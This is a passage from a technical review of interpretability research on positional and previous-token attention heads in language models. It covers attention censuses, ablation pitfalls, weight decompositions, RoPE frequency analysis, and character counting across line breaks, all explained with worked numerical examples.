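The same paper's census of attention, which leaves out the sinks, uses 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels and looks at 102,400 current tokens in all. Just over half of the non-sink attention stays within 64 tokens:

| Token attended to | Share of non-sink attention | Share per position |
|---|---|---|
| The current token | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| The previous token | 8.1% | 8.1% |
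| 2–8 tokens back | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| 9–16 tokens back | 6.4% | 0.8% |
| 17–64 tokens back | 12.7% | 0.3% |

The last column divides each share by the number of positions in the band. The previous token receives more attention than any other single position, but attention falls off gradually beyond it. Another 18.4% goes to content words 65 or more tokens back, and 17.3% to distant function tokens such as commas and articles. The remainder goes to repeated words, quotation marks, sentence starts and similar targets.

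The previous-token operation takes the largest share in 214 of Mistral-7B's 1,024 heads, about a fifth, but few of these are previous-token heads in the sense of the 2019 studies. Only one head in the model counts as nearly pure in any single operation. Merging all the local operations into one family makes 191 heads nearly pure. The number of positional heads therefore ranges from almost none to many, depending on how strictly they are defined.

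The share of non-sink attention going to the current token and the nearest 64 hardly changes with depth, at 48–57% in every group of layers. This counts against the claim that positional attention, in this broad sense, belongs to early layers. The sinks' share of all attention does vary, from 35–39% at layers 0 and 13 to 84% at layer 2. If the 48–57% range also holds within single layers, nearby tokens receive about a third of all attention in layer 0 and less than a tenth in layer 2. Layer 0 also contains the heads that carry most of the attention to distant function tokens, so not all of its heads are local.

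Other measurements in the paper do point to the early layers. One test shifts the positions of distant tokens by up to 64 places and checks which heads' attention scores change. The sensitive heads are concentrated in layer 1. A separate search through the weights looks for heads that supply the keys of later, long-range heads. Most of the strongest suppliers are in layers 0 and 1, and on average they give 49% of their attention to the previous token, against 1.8% for heads in general. The early layers thus seem to be special in having a few sharply positional heads, which an average over all heads conceals.

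As part of the census, the paper also tests how much the largest operations help with prediction. For each operation, it takes the 16 heads that account for most of it and turns their attention into a simple rule, such as "predict the token that comes after the attended stretch". It then adds the rule to a fixed word-based predictor and measures how much more often the result agrees with Mistral-7B's top choice. The rules for the current and previous token increase agreement by at most 0.08 percentage points, while rules based on 16 long-range copying heads increase it by about 1.6 points.

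We would expect that if previous-token heads gather information for later layers rather than predict anything directly. But the rules only detect copying. When a head attends to the previous token, the token after the attended one is the current token, so a rule that predicts that token is predicting a repeat. If the head's OV circuit stored a table of likely successors, neither of the paper's rules would detect it.

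### What ablation can distort

Zero, mean and resampling ablation each remove something slightly different from a previous-token head. (A further variant runs the model on an input with added noise.)

Suppose the head's output consists of a large constant vector and a smaller part that identifies the previous token. Zero ablation removes both. Later layers may depend on the constant part only because it was always there. If removing it disrupts them, the head will look more informative than it is.

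Mean ablation keeps the constant part of a head's output and removes information about the token's identity, which is usually what the researcher wants. The results can still be misleading, because the average output over thousands of different tokens may not resemble the output for any one of them. Mean ablation also doesn't measure what the head contributes regardless of context. If a head stored part of the unigram frequencies by raising the logits of common words by the same amount everywhere, mean ablation would leave that contribution in place.

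Resampling gives the later layers a normal output with the wrong content. If the head's output at "eat" comes from a text in which the previous token was "red", the later layers continue as though the text read "red eat". The damage then combines the loss of "to" with the effect of false information about "red". It also depends on the replacement text, because a text that happens to have "to" in the same place changes almost nothing.

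All these methods measure what happens after the rest of the network has reacted. Ferrando and colleagues warn that later components sometimes compensate for a missing one, which researchers call self-repair. If a head adds 1.6 to the logit of "fish", but removing it causes a later head to add 1.0, the logit falls by only 0.6, less than half of the first head's contribution. Redundancy can also make a head seem less important, but a redundant head supplies the same information even when nothing has been removed.

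Path patching changes only the route from one component to another, or to the logits, so a researcher can measure a head's direct effect separately from its effects through later components. When heads are redundant, researchers need to ablate several of them together.

An ablation can also target the attention pattern and leave the OV circuit untouched. This is the more direct test of a claim about where a head attends. The experiment with spread-out sink attention did this, and Bushnaq and colleagues target the query and key weights that produce the pattern.

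### One query part that steers several heads

The Goodfire model has 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embedding. It has four layers with six heads each, uses RoPE, and was trained on part of the Pile. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't want to assume that a head is the natural unit of analysis, so they broke the weight matrices into smaller pieces using a method they call adversarial parameter decomposition.

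1. **Splitting the matrices.** They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices of rank one, plus a small remainder. Each part reads a single direction in its input and writes a single direction in its output. The query weights of all six heads form one matrix, so one query part can affect several heads.
2. **Estimating importance.** A second neural network learns to give each part a value between 0 and 1 at every token. A value of 0 means that removing the part there should leave the model's output unchanged, and 1 means that the part must stay.
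3. **Testing by removal.** During training, they remove the supposedly unimportant parts wholly or partly, in random combinations and in combinations that an optimizer has chosen to do as much damage as possible. The output should survive both.
4. **Penalizing excess.** Further terms in the training objective favour using few parts at a time, and favour parts that are needed rarely.

They split 24 matrices into 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 turned out to be in use. An average token needs 205 of them.

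The attention score of a head then becomes a sum over pairs of parts:

score from i to j = sum over pairs of [ activation of query part at i × activation of key part at j × match of the two parts at offset i − j ]

The match between a query part and a key part depends on the offset between their tokens because RoPE rotates queries and keys by position. In layer 1, the largest query part, number 316, is important on 96.7% of tokens, and the largest key part, number 329, is important on 99.8%. If their activations are also fairly steady in size, the pair's contribution depends almost entirely on distance, which makes it a simple case of positional attention.

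The two parts match most strongly at short offsets and weakly or negatively at long ones, both in L1H1, where they have their largest weights, and in other heads of the layer. Bushnaq and colleagues tested the query part, number 316, by ablation. Removing it sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that otherwise attended there, while removing any other query part had no visible effect on the average pattern. Attention to recent tokens also disappeared when they subtracted only the contribution of the pair 316 and 329 from the attention scores on individual texts.

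Subtracting the pair is the more specific test, because query part 316 also works with other key parts. Both tests show that these weights produce attention to recent tokens. Neither measures how much worse the predictions become, so they don't estimate how useful the information is. The comparison with other query parts is also uneven, since number 316 is the largest and most of the others are active on only a fraction of tokens. A random query part of the same size would be a better control.

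Several heads that attend to the same neighbour might all fetch the same information. To check, Bushnaq and colleagues compared the directions that the heads' OV circuits read and write, weighting each direction by how much real data varies along it. They left out L1H4, which takes little part in previous-token attention. Among the other five heads, the overlap in read directions was close to that of random matrices or slightly below it, and the overlap in write directions was close to random or slightly above. The effects are weak, as the researchers acknowledge, but they suggest that the heads carry different parts of the information rather than duplicating it. Each head can carry only 128 of the 768 dimensions, so five heads with no overlap could carry up to 640. Ablating L1H1 alone would then remove one portion of the information about the previous token and leave the others in place.

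### Attention to punctuation and line breaks

Some of the remaining 40% or so of L1H1's attention follows a different key part, number 119, which responds to punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words such as "the" and "and". This key part is important on 16% of tokens. It pairs with the same nearly constant query part, number 316, but the match is strongest at longer offsets.

As a result, the heads attend to earlier boundaries in the text, over different ranges. L1H4 can attend to a full stop or comma far back, L1H0 and L1H5 attend a few tokens back, and L1H1 mostly attends more to its own position when the current token is such a boundary. A single head therefore combines attention by position with attention by content, and one query part contributes to both, so classifying whole heads as "positional" or "other" misses this combination.

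In one example, the model gives a probability of 0.547 to the closing bracket ">" after the text "< u , v". Layer-1 attention from "v" reaches the opening bracket, three tokens back, through query part 316, partly because that token is recent and partly because it is a bracket. When the researchers removed the layer's attention output parts at "v", the probability fell to 0.015. The model needs attention to recent tokens to make this prediction, and a bigram table could not make it, because "v" alone does not indicate an open bracket.

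The same example shows how zero ablation can mislead. Removing a part from the weights is equivalent to setting its output to zero. In layer 3, removing the relevant attention output parts lowered the probability only from 0.547 to 0.498 as long as one particular part stayed, but removing that part destroyed the prediction. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* attributes this to the part's role in setting the typical size of activations, not to any sophisticated computation. A researcher who zeroed the whole layer's attention output would have concluded that it was essential for closing the bracket.

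### Could the shared part be an artefact?

A method that looks for sparse parts will return sparse parts, whether or not the model works that way. One check is whether the parts can still do the model's job. The following figures from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* give the loss on held-out text, where lower is better:

| What the researchers ran | Loss |
|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 |
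| All the parts together, without the remainder | 2.72 |
| Unimportant parts at random strengths | 2.84 |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

The parts add up to almost exactly the original model, but this doesn't show that the split is the right one. Keeping only the parts that the method marks as important raises the loss to 2.94. The original model had already reached that loss after about 12% of its training compute, so the discarded parts contributed a good deal to its performance.

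In the harsher adversarial test, an optimizer searches for the combination of "unimportant" parts whose removal does the most damage. Damage is measured as the KL divergence between the damaged and original networks' predictions, which is zero if they are identical. It is 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80, and 40.2 after 320, when the damaged network gives practically no probability to tokens that were likely under the original. So the model depends on some combinations of the "unimportant" parts.

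Bushnaq and colleagues reply that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. An adversary with enough steps could exploit random interference from circuits that play no part in a prediction, so even a correct decomposition might fail. They admit they have no satisfying rule for how much robustness is enough. In the method's favour, the number of parts it used stayed roughly the same when it had between half and four times as many available, whereas rival methods kept splitting their units into finer ones.

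I think these failures are mainly evidence against the claim that everything outside a short list is irrelevant. They matter less for the finding about recent tokens, because the attention patterns come from the original model and need no decomposition. Subtracting query part 316 from the weights also has the reported effect on attention regardless of how the researchers found that part.

It is still unclear whether several positional heads share one mechanism or merely read the same input. A head can attend by position only if its query varies little from token to token, so every positional head in a layer is likely to read a nearly constant direction of the residual stream. A decomposition whose parts can span heads would naturally group those readings into one part. Calling that part a single mechanism is then partly a choice of description, although it correctly predicts that a single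 ablation in the weights affects all the heads at once.

### Looking for a next-token table

Bushnaq and colleagues analyse three attention behaviours in detail: attention to recent tokens, attention to boundaries, and attention from verbs such as "is" back to "it" or "there". None of these is a lookup from a token to its likely successors.

The closest thing to a lookup in the case studies runs through MLP layers. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The strongest contribution comes from "princess". The first MLP layer adds information about femaleness to the stream, and attention in the last layer carries it one position forward to "lost". Removing the output part that delivers this information changes the top prediction to "his". The next strongest contribution starts from "lost" and passes through MLP parts in layers 0 and 2, which raise the scores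 of pronouns such as "her". This second route depends only on the current token and uses no attention head, so it behaves like a stored bigram.

This account covers only one sentence and may not generalize, and it is incomplete even for that sentence. A set of six parts that covers the two routes gives "her" a probability of 0.895 when everything else is switched off. When adversarially chosen combinations of the other parts are switched on, the probability drops below 0.0005. A larger set of 150 parts holds up better, at 0.443, but still falls short of the original.

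Some labels in the decomposition do sound like bigrams. One value part in layer 1 is labeled as firing on "there", "where" and "here" and predicting forms of "to be". An automatic procedure generated these labels, and the researchers note that it sometimes misses what a part does. Since "is" often follows "there" in ordinary text, the label may describe that pattern in the text rather than the part's output. Settling this would require multiplying the part's output through to the logits, or removing the part and checking whether "is" becomes less likely after "there".

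The analysis also neglects the places where stored bigrams are most likely to be. The researchers didn't decompose the embedding and unembedding matrices, so their inventory lacks the direct path. The model uses the same matrix for both, so other components have to store the order of word pairs. The detailed study of attention covers layer 1, the second of four layers, but by the first-quarter convention only layer 0 is early in this model. Layer 0 contains 3,709 of the roughly 10,000 parts in use, more than any other layer, yet the researchers didn't study its attention heads in comparable detail.

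## What the weights of early heads encode

The first layer's attention scores in GPT-2 small can be computed from the weights alone, because the heads in that layer receive the sum of two stored vectors, one for the token and one for its position in the text. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) used this in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* to separate the effect of position from the effect of the tokens. They were studying detokenization, the process by which early layers reassemble words that the tokenizer has split.

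### Six terms in one attention score

At slot i, GPT-2 adds the token's embedding e_i to the position embedding p_i. LayerNorm, the rescaling step before each block, then divides the sum by its standard deviation σ_i. (Kamoda and colleagues fold its other steps, which are linear, into the neighbouring weights.) A first-layer head therefore receives

x_i = (e_i + p_i) / σ_i

GPT-2 also adds a constant bias vector to every query and another to every key. Before the division by √d, the score between the current slot i and slot j is

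(x_i W_Q + b_Q) · (x_j W_K + b_K)

Multiplying this out gives four products. Two of them contain the key bias b_K but not x_j, so they add the same amount to the score of every slot the head can see, and the softmax cancels them. The key bias has no effect at all. That leaves

score = x_i M x_jᵀ + b x_jᵀ, where M = W_Q W_Kᵀ and b = b_Q W_Kᵀ

Replacing x_i and x_j with their token and position parts splits the first product into four terms and the second into two:

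| Term | Formula | Depends mainly on |
|---|---|---|
| Token–token | e_i M e_jᵀ / σ_i σ_j | both tokens |
| Position–position | p_i M p_jᵀ / σ_i σ_j | both slots |
| Position–token | p_i M e_jᵀ / σ_i σ_j | the current slot and the attended token |
| Token–position | e_i M p_jᵀ / σ_i σ_j | the current token and the attended slot |
| Token bias | b e_jᵀ / σ_j | the attended token |
| Position bias | b p_jᵀ / σ_j | the attended slot |

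The separation isn't perfect, because each σ depends on both a token and its position. To see which terms matter, Kamoda and colleagues subtracted each term in turn from the scores and measured how much the attention pattern changed. The two mixed terms in the middle of the table mattered least in heads 1 and 7 (counting from zero), the two heads they discuss most.

### A ramp and a wave

The position bias rises steadily with the slot number, apart from irregularities at the two ends, so it favors late slots whatever the current slot is. A head can't attend past the current token, so the latest slots it can attend to are also the nearest, and the bias in effect favors short offsets.

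The position–position term looks more like a wave. When the current token is at position 500, the term rises and falls along the text, with high values near that token. On its own, it would also favour some distant tokens where the wave peaks again.

Suppose, for illustration, that after division by √d the position bias rises by 0.05 per slot and the wave, which is added to it, repeats every 200 slots. A token 200 slots back is on a crest, like the current token, but its position bias is lower by 10, so it gets only e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005, times as much attention. The previous token's position bias is lower by only 0.05, so it gets about 95% as much attention as the current one. In GPT-2's actual weights, too, the softmax almost entirely suppresses the wave and concentrates attention on nearby tokens.

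A gentle ramp like the one in the example makes a head attend to nearby tokens, but it can't produce a previous-token head because the current token always scores at least as high as the one before it.

Kamoda and colleagues compared the prediction from the two position terms with the model's attention at slot 500 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The prediction matched well for head 7 but not for head 1. They attribute the mismatch to the token–token term, which ranges from about −50 to 100 in head 1, while the position–position term stays between about −40 and 0. In head 1, the token–token term is highest for tokens identical to the current one.

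### Which word pieces belong together

GPT-2's tokenizer splits " sapiens" into "_sap" and "iens", where the underscore stands for a space. Kamoda and colleagues took "iens" as the current token and computed its token–token score with each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. "_sap" scored highest in heads 4 and 7, and "Al", as in "Aliens", came second in head 7. For "tarian", "Liber" scored highest in head 4. For "_Jackson", the top three tokens in head 7 were "_Peter", "_Jesse" and "_Michael".

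Examples like these could be coincidences, so the researchers also evaluated each head over the whole vocabulary using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Here, AUROC is roughly the chance that a token that came before "iens" in OpenWebText scores higher than one that didn't, with common predecessors counting for more than rare ones. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random one gives 0.5.

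For a small example, suppose "iens" follows "_sap" eight times and "Al" twice, and never follows "_red", "_of" or "_the". A head gives "_sap" a score of 9, "_the" 6, "Al" 5, "_red" 2 and "_of" 1. "_sap" beats all three of the tokens that never precede "iens", and "Al" beats two of the three. Weighting by the counts gives

AUROC = 0.8 × 3/3 + 0.2 × 2/3 ≈ 0.93

Averaged over current tokens, head 7 has the highest AUROC at 0.88, followed by head 11 at 0.81 and head 6 at 0.79. Head 4 has a good top match for "iens" but scores only 0.69, because AUROC depends on the entire ranking. Four heads fall below 0.5. Head 5 is the lowest at 0.29, which is further from chance than several of the heads above 0.5. It tends to give real predecessors lower scores than other tokens, so reversing its ranking would give 0.71.

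Token frequency may explain some of this. Words like "the" and "of" precede many tokens, so a head that gave common tokens higher token–token scores would beat 0.5 even if it stored nothing about particular pairs. Ranking the vocabulary by frequency would give a better baseline than 0.5. But the "iens" and "_Jackson" examples are hard to explain by frequency, because "_sap" and "_Jesse" are not especially common.

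The calculation used no text, so the match between "iens" and "_sap" must be stored in the weights, in the embeddings and the QK circuit together. It is a statistic about neighbouring tokens, but the model can't use it to predict "iens", because the table gives the probable previous token and a bigram prediction requires the likely next one. When the model is at "_sap", "iens" isn't in the text yet, so no head can use it as a query. By the time the query for "iens" finds "_sap", the model is predicting whatever follows "sapiens".

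This is the reverse of the copying heads in one-layer models, where the QK circuit could link "eat" to an earlier "lunch" because "lunch" is a likely successor. A QK table can therefore link tokens to likely predecessors or likely successors, so the frequent pairs in it may not help with prediction. Repeating the AUROC calculation with successors in place of predecessors would be a simple check. Head 7's output when it attends to "_sap" depends on its OV circuit.

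The analysis also doesn't fully explain detokenization. Most tokens are whole words and don't need to be joined to the one before, so some mechanism has to weaken the preference for nearby tokens in those cases. Kamoda and colleagues leave identifying that mechanism to future work.

### Token frequency and LayerNorm

The token bias, which depends only on the attended token, is negatively correlated with unigram frequency. Its rank correlation with a token's count in OpenWebText is −0.68 in head 7 and −0.31 in head 1, so rare tokens tend to attract more attention whatever the current token is. This is plausible, since a rare word usually carries more information than a comma. The bias is also a second kind of frequency information in the QK circuit that isn't a prediction, because it directs attention towards rare tokens instead of raising the logits of common ones, as a unigram prediction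 would.

Rare tokens also have embeddings with a larger variance (the rank correlation with count is −0.63), and longer vectors give larger dot products. This alone can't explain the token bias, because the correlations with frequency were measured after LayerNorm, which divides by the standard deviation and makes the embeddings almost equally long. The frequency information must therefore also lie in the directions of the embeddings.

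The same LayerNorm division shrinks a rare token's whole vector, including the position part, so position presumably counts for slightly less when the attended token is rare.

LayerNorm may also help to create GPT-2's attention sink at the start of the text. The position embedding for the first slot has an exceptionally large variance, and the scores there are negative before LayerNorm divides by the standard deviation σ. Dividing −40 by 10 gives −4, so a large σ can raise a low score enough to make it the highest. In longer texts, the position bias for nearby tokens can outgrow this advantage, and the first slot then loses most of its attention.

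### Previous-token heads that survive blurred positions

The ramp in layer 0 favours nearby tokens without singling out the previous one. GPT-2's main previous-token heads don't seem to work by matching the embedding for each position with the embedding for the position before, although that would be the obvious way to build a true previous-token head.

Averaging GPT-2 small's 1,024 position embeddings in groups of ten, so that ten neighbouring positions share one vector, leaves the model's output almost unchanged. Performance starts to break down only with groups of about 50 or 100. On a prompt where word order decides whether "apple" or "orange" comes next, the model still gives the right word a probability above 99%. The attention patterns of three leading previous-token heads, L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11 (layer 2, head 2 and so on), also look the same as before, which would be less likely if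 the heads relied on exact positions.

In a quick visual comparison of all 144 heads, the averaging mattered most for heads 4 and 7 of layer 0, the two that match "iens" with "_sap". If these heads join neighbouring pieces of a word, they would need fairly exact positions, but the visual comparison is weak evidence.

The other heads get positional information because tokens can only attend backwards. An early-layer head that spreads its attention evenly over all earlier tokens writes a slightly different output at each position, because it averages over more tokens later in the text. Feeding the model a single word repeated 1,024 times and recording the residual stream shows this effect. The word never changes, so any variation between positions must reflect position. Averaging these position signals in groups of ten just before layer 2 badly damages L2H2's attention pattern.

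L2H2 combines this signal with a mechanism that depends on the tokens. Its scores rise towards the end of the text, which would favour the current token, but the head also lowers the score of any token that matches the current one, including the current token itself. As an invented example, suppose position alone gives scores of 10 to the current token, 9 to the previous one, 8 to the one before that and so on, and that a match lowers a score by 3. The current token's score drops to 7, and the softmax gives the previous token about 0.58 of the attention in a long text.

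This method fails when a word is immediately repeated. In "very very", the previous token also matches the current one and its score drops from 9 to 6, so the token two places back scores highest. L4H11 has trouble with such repetitions. A head can therefore look positional when its attention is averaged over many texts, even though its QK circuit finds the position by comparing tokens.

L4H11 is much sharper than the others and gives the previous token about a hundred times as much attention as everything else combined. It seems to collect signals from less precise heads in earlier layers. Averaging the position signals just before layer 4 barely affects it, while preventing every fifth token from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3 disrupts its pattern. L4H11 is the most exact previous-token head in GPT-2 small, but it comes after the early layers under the first-quarter convention.

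The model also appears to use L4H11's output for in-context copying. In one prompt, the model predicts "turtle" with a probability of 99% because "turtle" followed "ninja" earlier in the text. Redirecting the head's attention so that "pirate" appears to follow "ninja", and doubling the head's output, makes "pirate" the top prediction at 65%. Redirecting attention without the doubling has little effect, perhaps because the earlier heads supply the same information.

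### RoPE scores as a sum of waves

Most recent open models use RoPE, which has no position vectors to average, and the weights of their previous-token heads also look different. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) compares models on a statistic computed from each head's QK weights. On this statistic, a model's five strongest previous-token heads typically rank in the top fifth of its heads if it uses RoPE, and in the bottom quarter if it uses learned positions or ALiBi, a fixed penalty for distance. GPT-2's weights are therefore a poor guide to what to look for in the weights of Llama or Pythia.

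RoPE treats a query as a list of pairs of numbers and each pair as an arrow in a plane, and does the same with keys. It rotates arrow number ℓ of the query at slot i by an angle i × θ_ℓ, and the corresponding arrow of the key at slot j by j × θ_ℓ. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them, and after the rotation that angle has changed by θ_ℓ times the offset. Adding up all the pairs gives

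score(i, j) = sum over ℓ of [ A_ℓ × cos( θ_ℓ × (i − j) + φ_ℓ ) ]

Here A_ℓ is the product of the two arrows' lengths, and φ_ℓ is the angle between them before the rotation. The frequencies θ_ℓ are fixed in advance and, in the standard version, range from 1 radian per token down to roughly 1/10,000.

In general, A_ℓ and φ_ℓ depend on the two tokens. But if a head produces the same query and the same key for every token, A_ℓ and φ_ℓ are constant and the score depends only on the offset. Training can then adjust the angles φ_ℓ to set the offset at which the score peaks. For a previous-token head, each φ_ℓ should equal −θ_ℓ, so that every cosine reaches its maximum at offset 1.

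Take three frequencies, 1, 0.5 and 0.1, with these angles and with A_ℓ = 4 for each (after the division by √d). For a text of six tokens, the head's attention from the last token is:

| Offset | cos, θ = 1 | cos, θ = 0.5 | cos, θ = 0.1 | Sum × 4 | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.540 | 0.878 | 0.995 | 9.65 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 12.00 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.540 | 0.878 | 0.995 | 9.65 | 0.08 |
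| 3 | −0.416 | 0.540 | 0.980 | 4.42 | 0.0004 |
| 4 | −0.990 | 0.071 | 0.955 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 5 | −0.654 | −0.416 | 0.921 | −0.59 | 0.00 |

Doubling the amplitudes to 8 would raise the attention on the previous token to 0.98. The frequencies contribute very unequally. The previous token gets only 0.42 without the wave at θ = 1, but still gets 0.84 without the wave at θ = 0.1, because that wave adds nearly the same amount at all six tokens.

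In a longer text, the three waves would partly realign at offset 13, giving a score of 8.67. Real heads have many more frequencies (64 in Qwen2.5-7B and 128 in Gemma-7B), which makes such accidental second peaks easier to cancel.

### Nearly constant queries and keys

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, looked for this mechanism in Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3-8B-Instruct. They call the pattern a slash because attention at a fixed offset appears as a diagonal line in a plot of the attention matrix. They count a head as having the pattern if it gives at least 0.1 of its attention, on average, to one offset. They measured this on 500 long prompts cut to 6,000 tokens, ignoring the first four positions because these often act as attention sinks.

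The threshold is far above chance in a text of that length, but a head can meet it with most of its attention on other positions. All three models have heads that meet it at offsets below 5.

The researchers then repeated the measurement on prompts of 6,000 random tokens. The scores were generally at least as high as on real text. This test is close to the definition in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026), which calls a head positional if shuffling the input tokens leaves its attention pattern unchanged, and symbolic if the attention follows the tokens to their new places.

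To find out why the words matter so little, Cheng and colleagues stacked a head's queries for a whole prompt into one matrix, before RoPE rotated them, and did the same with its keys. If all the vectors in a matrix point in the same direction, it has rank one. They measured how close each matrix comes to this by dividing its largest squared singular value by the sum of all its squared singular values, which gives 1 for a rank-one matrix. For the slash heads of each model, the average result was above 0.9 for the queries, the keys or both, and it was lower for heads in general. The lengths of the vectors varied by at most 12% relative to their mean.

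If only the keys are constant, the score can't depend on the attended token, but A_ℓ and φ_ℓ can still change with the current token. Such a head might attend one token back from a noun and three back from a verb. This is less likely as a general explanation because the prompts were random, and a head whose offset kept changing would be unlikely to reach the threshold at any single offset.

In the first layer of Gemma-7B and Llama3-8B, the token embeddings all lean to some extent in a common direction, which Cheng and colleagues describe as lying near a cone. The query and key matrices of these heads amplify that direction, although neither the weight matrices nor the residual stream vectors are close to rank one by themselves. The effect is strong in Gemma and moderate in Llama. For Qwen2.5-7B, Cheng and colleagues attribute the near-constant queries and keys to large bias vectors. The query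 part in the Goodfire model that was important on almost every token is also consistent with queries that vary little between tokens.

They tested the frequencies by leaving some unrotated, which turns each affected wave into a constant that the softmax ignores. They divided the frequencies into high, medium and low groups and switched off six frequencies, about a tenth of the total, from one group at a time. In all three models, switching off high frequencies most reduced the attention at the head's preferred offset. Medium frequencies had a mild effect and low ones the least, much as in the six-token example.

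Cheng and colleagues also prove that gradient descent turns the first layer of a small two-layer model into a near-perfect previous-token head if the embeddings share a common direction and the high frequencies add up to a sharp peak. The proof assumes much of what it explains, because it allows the first layer's queries and keys to use only the common direction. The value matrices are fixed to copy the input, so the head passes tokens on unchanged and stores no next-token frequencies. The proof does show that a model can learn positional attention from a task that rewards moving information one place along, without a next-token table.

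Some heads also favour offsets above 500. In Qwen2.5-7B, Cheng and colleagues report L0H7 at offset 937, L1H11 at 804 and L2H6 at 1,934, and these patterns also persist on random tokens. They found such heads in Llama3-8B too. Gemma-7B's context was too short for the test, so the results don't show whether it has them.

These long-range patterns are faint. The threshold for them is an average attention of 0.001, and a head that spread its attention evenly over all the tokens it could see would average about 0.0004 at offset 937. L0H7 also has several preferred offsets, all of 900 or more, as would be expected if the waves came back into phase at long distances, like the three waves at offset 13. It is unclear whether a token exactly 937 places back is useful to the model.

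The study only partly supports the idea that positional heads are found in early layers. Its clearest examples in Qwen2.5-7B at offsets 0 and 1 are in layers 18 and 21 of 28, while the example at offset 2 is in layer 1. The faint long-range heads are in layers 0 to 2.

### Mostly low frequencies in Gemma-7B

An earlier study of the same Gemma model seems at first to contradict the finding about high frequencies. In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) measured the average lengths of the query and key vectors at each frequency on ten Shakespeare quotations. The product of the two lengths is the most that a frequency can add to an attention score. In every layer, the low frequencies had by far the longest vectors on average. *Probing Rotary Position Embeddings through Frequency Entropy* also describes the earlier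 findings on high and low frequencies as conflicting.

The two studies agree about positional heads, though. Barbero and colleagues averaged over all 16 heads in a layer, most of which aren't positional. When they examined the first layer's heads individually, heads 5 and 8 stood out for using the high frequencies, and both attend by position. The first layer also contains a clean previous-token head, and the last layer has one that attends to the current token. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* reports that in Pythia-410m, Pythia-1.4B and a Llama model, heads that attend more to the previous token tend to rely more on RoPE's rotation. In Llama, the link is strongest at high frequencies.

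Long arrows at a low frequency don't imply much positional information. At 1/10,000 of a radian per token, an arrow turns by only 0.01 radians over 100 tokens, so its contribution hardly depends on the token's position, though it can depend strongly on which token it is. Barbero and colleagues suspect that Gemma therefore uses the low frequencies to carry meaning. When they trained 2-billion-parameter models without rotating the lowest frequencies, performance improved.

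Barbero and colleagues also prove that under RoPE, for any query and any offset, there is a key that puts the attention peak at that offset. RoPE is commonly said to make attention fade with distance, as its inventors argued. That happens if all queries and keys are the same vector of ones, but for random vectors the average score is zero at every distance. A RoPE model therefore has to learn a preference for nearby tokens, as GPT-2 did. It can do so in a single step, which may be why Gemma-7B has a clean previous-token head in its first layer, while GPT-2 small's sharpest one is in the fifth.

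### Counting characters since the last line break

Some early heads follow a regular pattern that a profile by offset would miss. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found such heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They studied how the model decides when to start a new line in text wrapped at a fixed width. The model has to track how many characters are in the current line, although its input is a sequence of tokens that does not directly include their lengths.

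The researchers removed the line breaks from a range of prose texts and put them back at fixed widths between 15 and 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability.

Much of the counting happens in layer 0. Each of the heads involved attends to the last line break for a certain number of tokens and then shifts its attention to recent tokens. L0H1, for example, works roughly like this:

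1. **Up to about four tokens into the line,** it attends to the line break. Its OV circuit then writes that the line is about 5 to 20 characters long.
2. **As the line grows,** its attention moves over to the preceding four to eight tokens, and its output is a mixture of the two cases.
3. **Once it no longer attends to the line break,** it writes a default of about 40 characters, or eight tokens of five characters each. If the tokens it attends to are short, it lowers this estimate, and if they are long, it raises it.

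The other heads switch at different distances. Each head gives a crude estimate of the character count, but their sum is fairly accurate. The combined output of five heads in layer 0 accounts for 93% of the variance in the count, and eleven heads from the first two layers account for 97%. Their combined outputs form a rippled curve in the residual stream, and Gurnee and colleagues note that GPT-2's position embeddings form a similar curve.

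While L0H1 attends to the line break, its offset grows by one with every token, so averaging by offset would spread the attention over several values and make the head look only vaguely local. The head isn't positional in the sense of the shuffling test, since moving the line break moves the attention, but when it stops attending to the line break depends on how far back the break is. The OV circuit of such a head stores the lengths of individual tokens, so a token table in an early head need not be a table of successors.

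Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses the count by removing the few directions that encode it from the residual stream in one early layer. Compared with removing the same number of random directions, this raised the loss substantially only where the next token was a line break. In a second experiment, they took a line that was 42 characters long so far and replaced its count with the average signal for other lengths. Changing six dimensions at the last two tokens, in three adjacent layers, was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

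These experiments show that the model uses the count, but they don't remove the heads that produce it. The evidence for the heads comes from their weights, their attention patterns, and a test with misleading input. In code diffs, the string "@@" can mark a point where the count for a line should restart, and some of the counting heads attend to it there. When the researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary prose without changing the length of the line, those heads attended to it as well, and the model no longer predicted the line break properly. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect. Strings that drew more attention away from the line break tended to disrupt the prediction more.

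## Training small models on data with known statistics

Attention patterns and weights show what a head can do, but when a model is trained on web text, it is hard to tell which regularity in the data shaped the head. Artificial data removes much of this uncertainty because researchers choose the frequencies. They can also test the model on texts that contradict the training frequencies, to see whether its predictions follow the frequencies stored in its weights or the context.

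### Bigrams that hold in every text and bigrams that hold in one

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) built this conflict into their data in *Birth of a Transformer*. Their tokens are the 65 characters in a small Shakespeare collection, and most of each 256-character sequence follows that collection's bigram frequencies. The exceptions are a few trigger characters. For each sequence, the researchers drew a random output character for each trigger, and that character always followed the trigger in that sequence. It is as if "dumplings" followed every "eat" in one text and "soup" followed every "eat" in another, while other words kept their usual successors.

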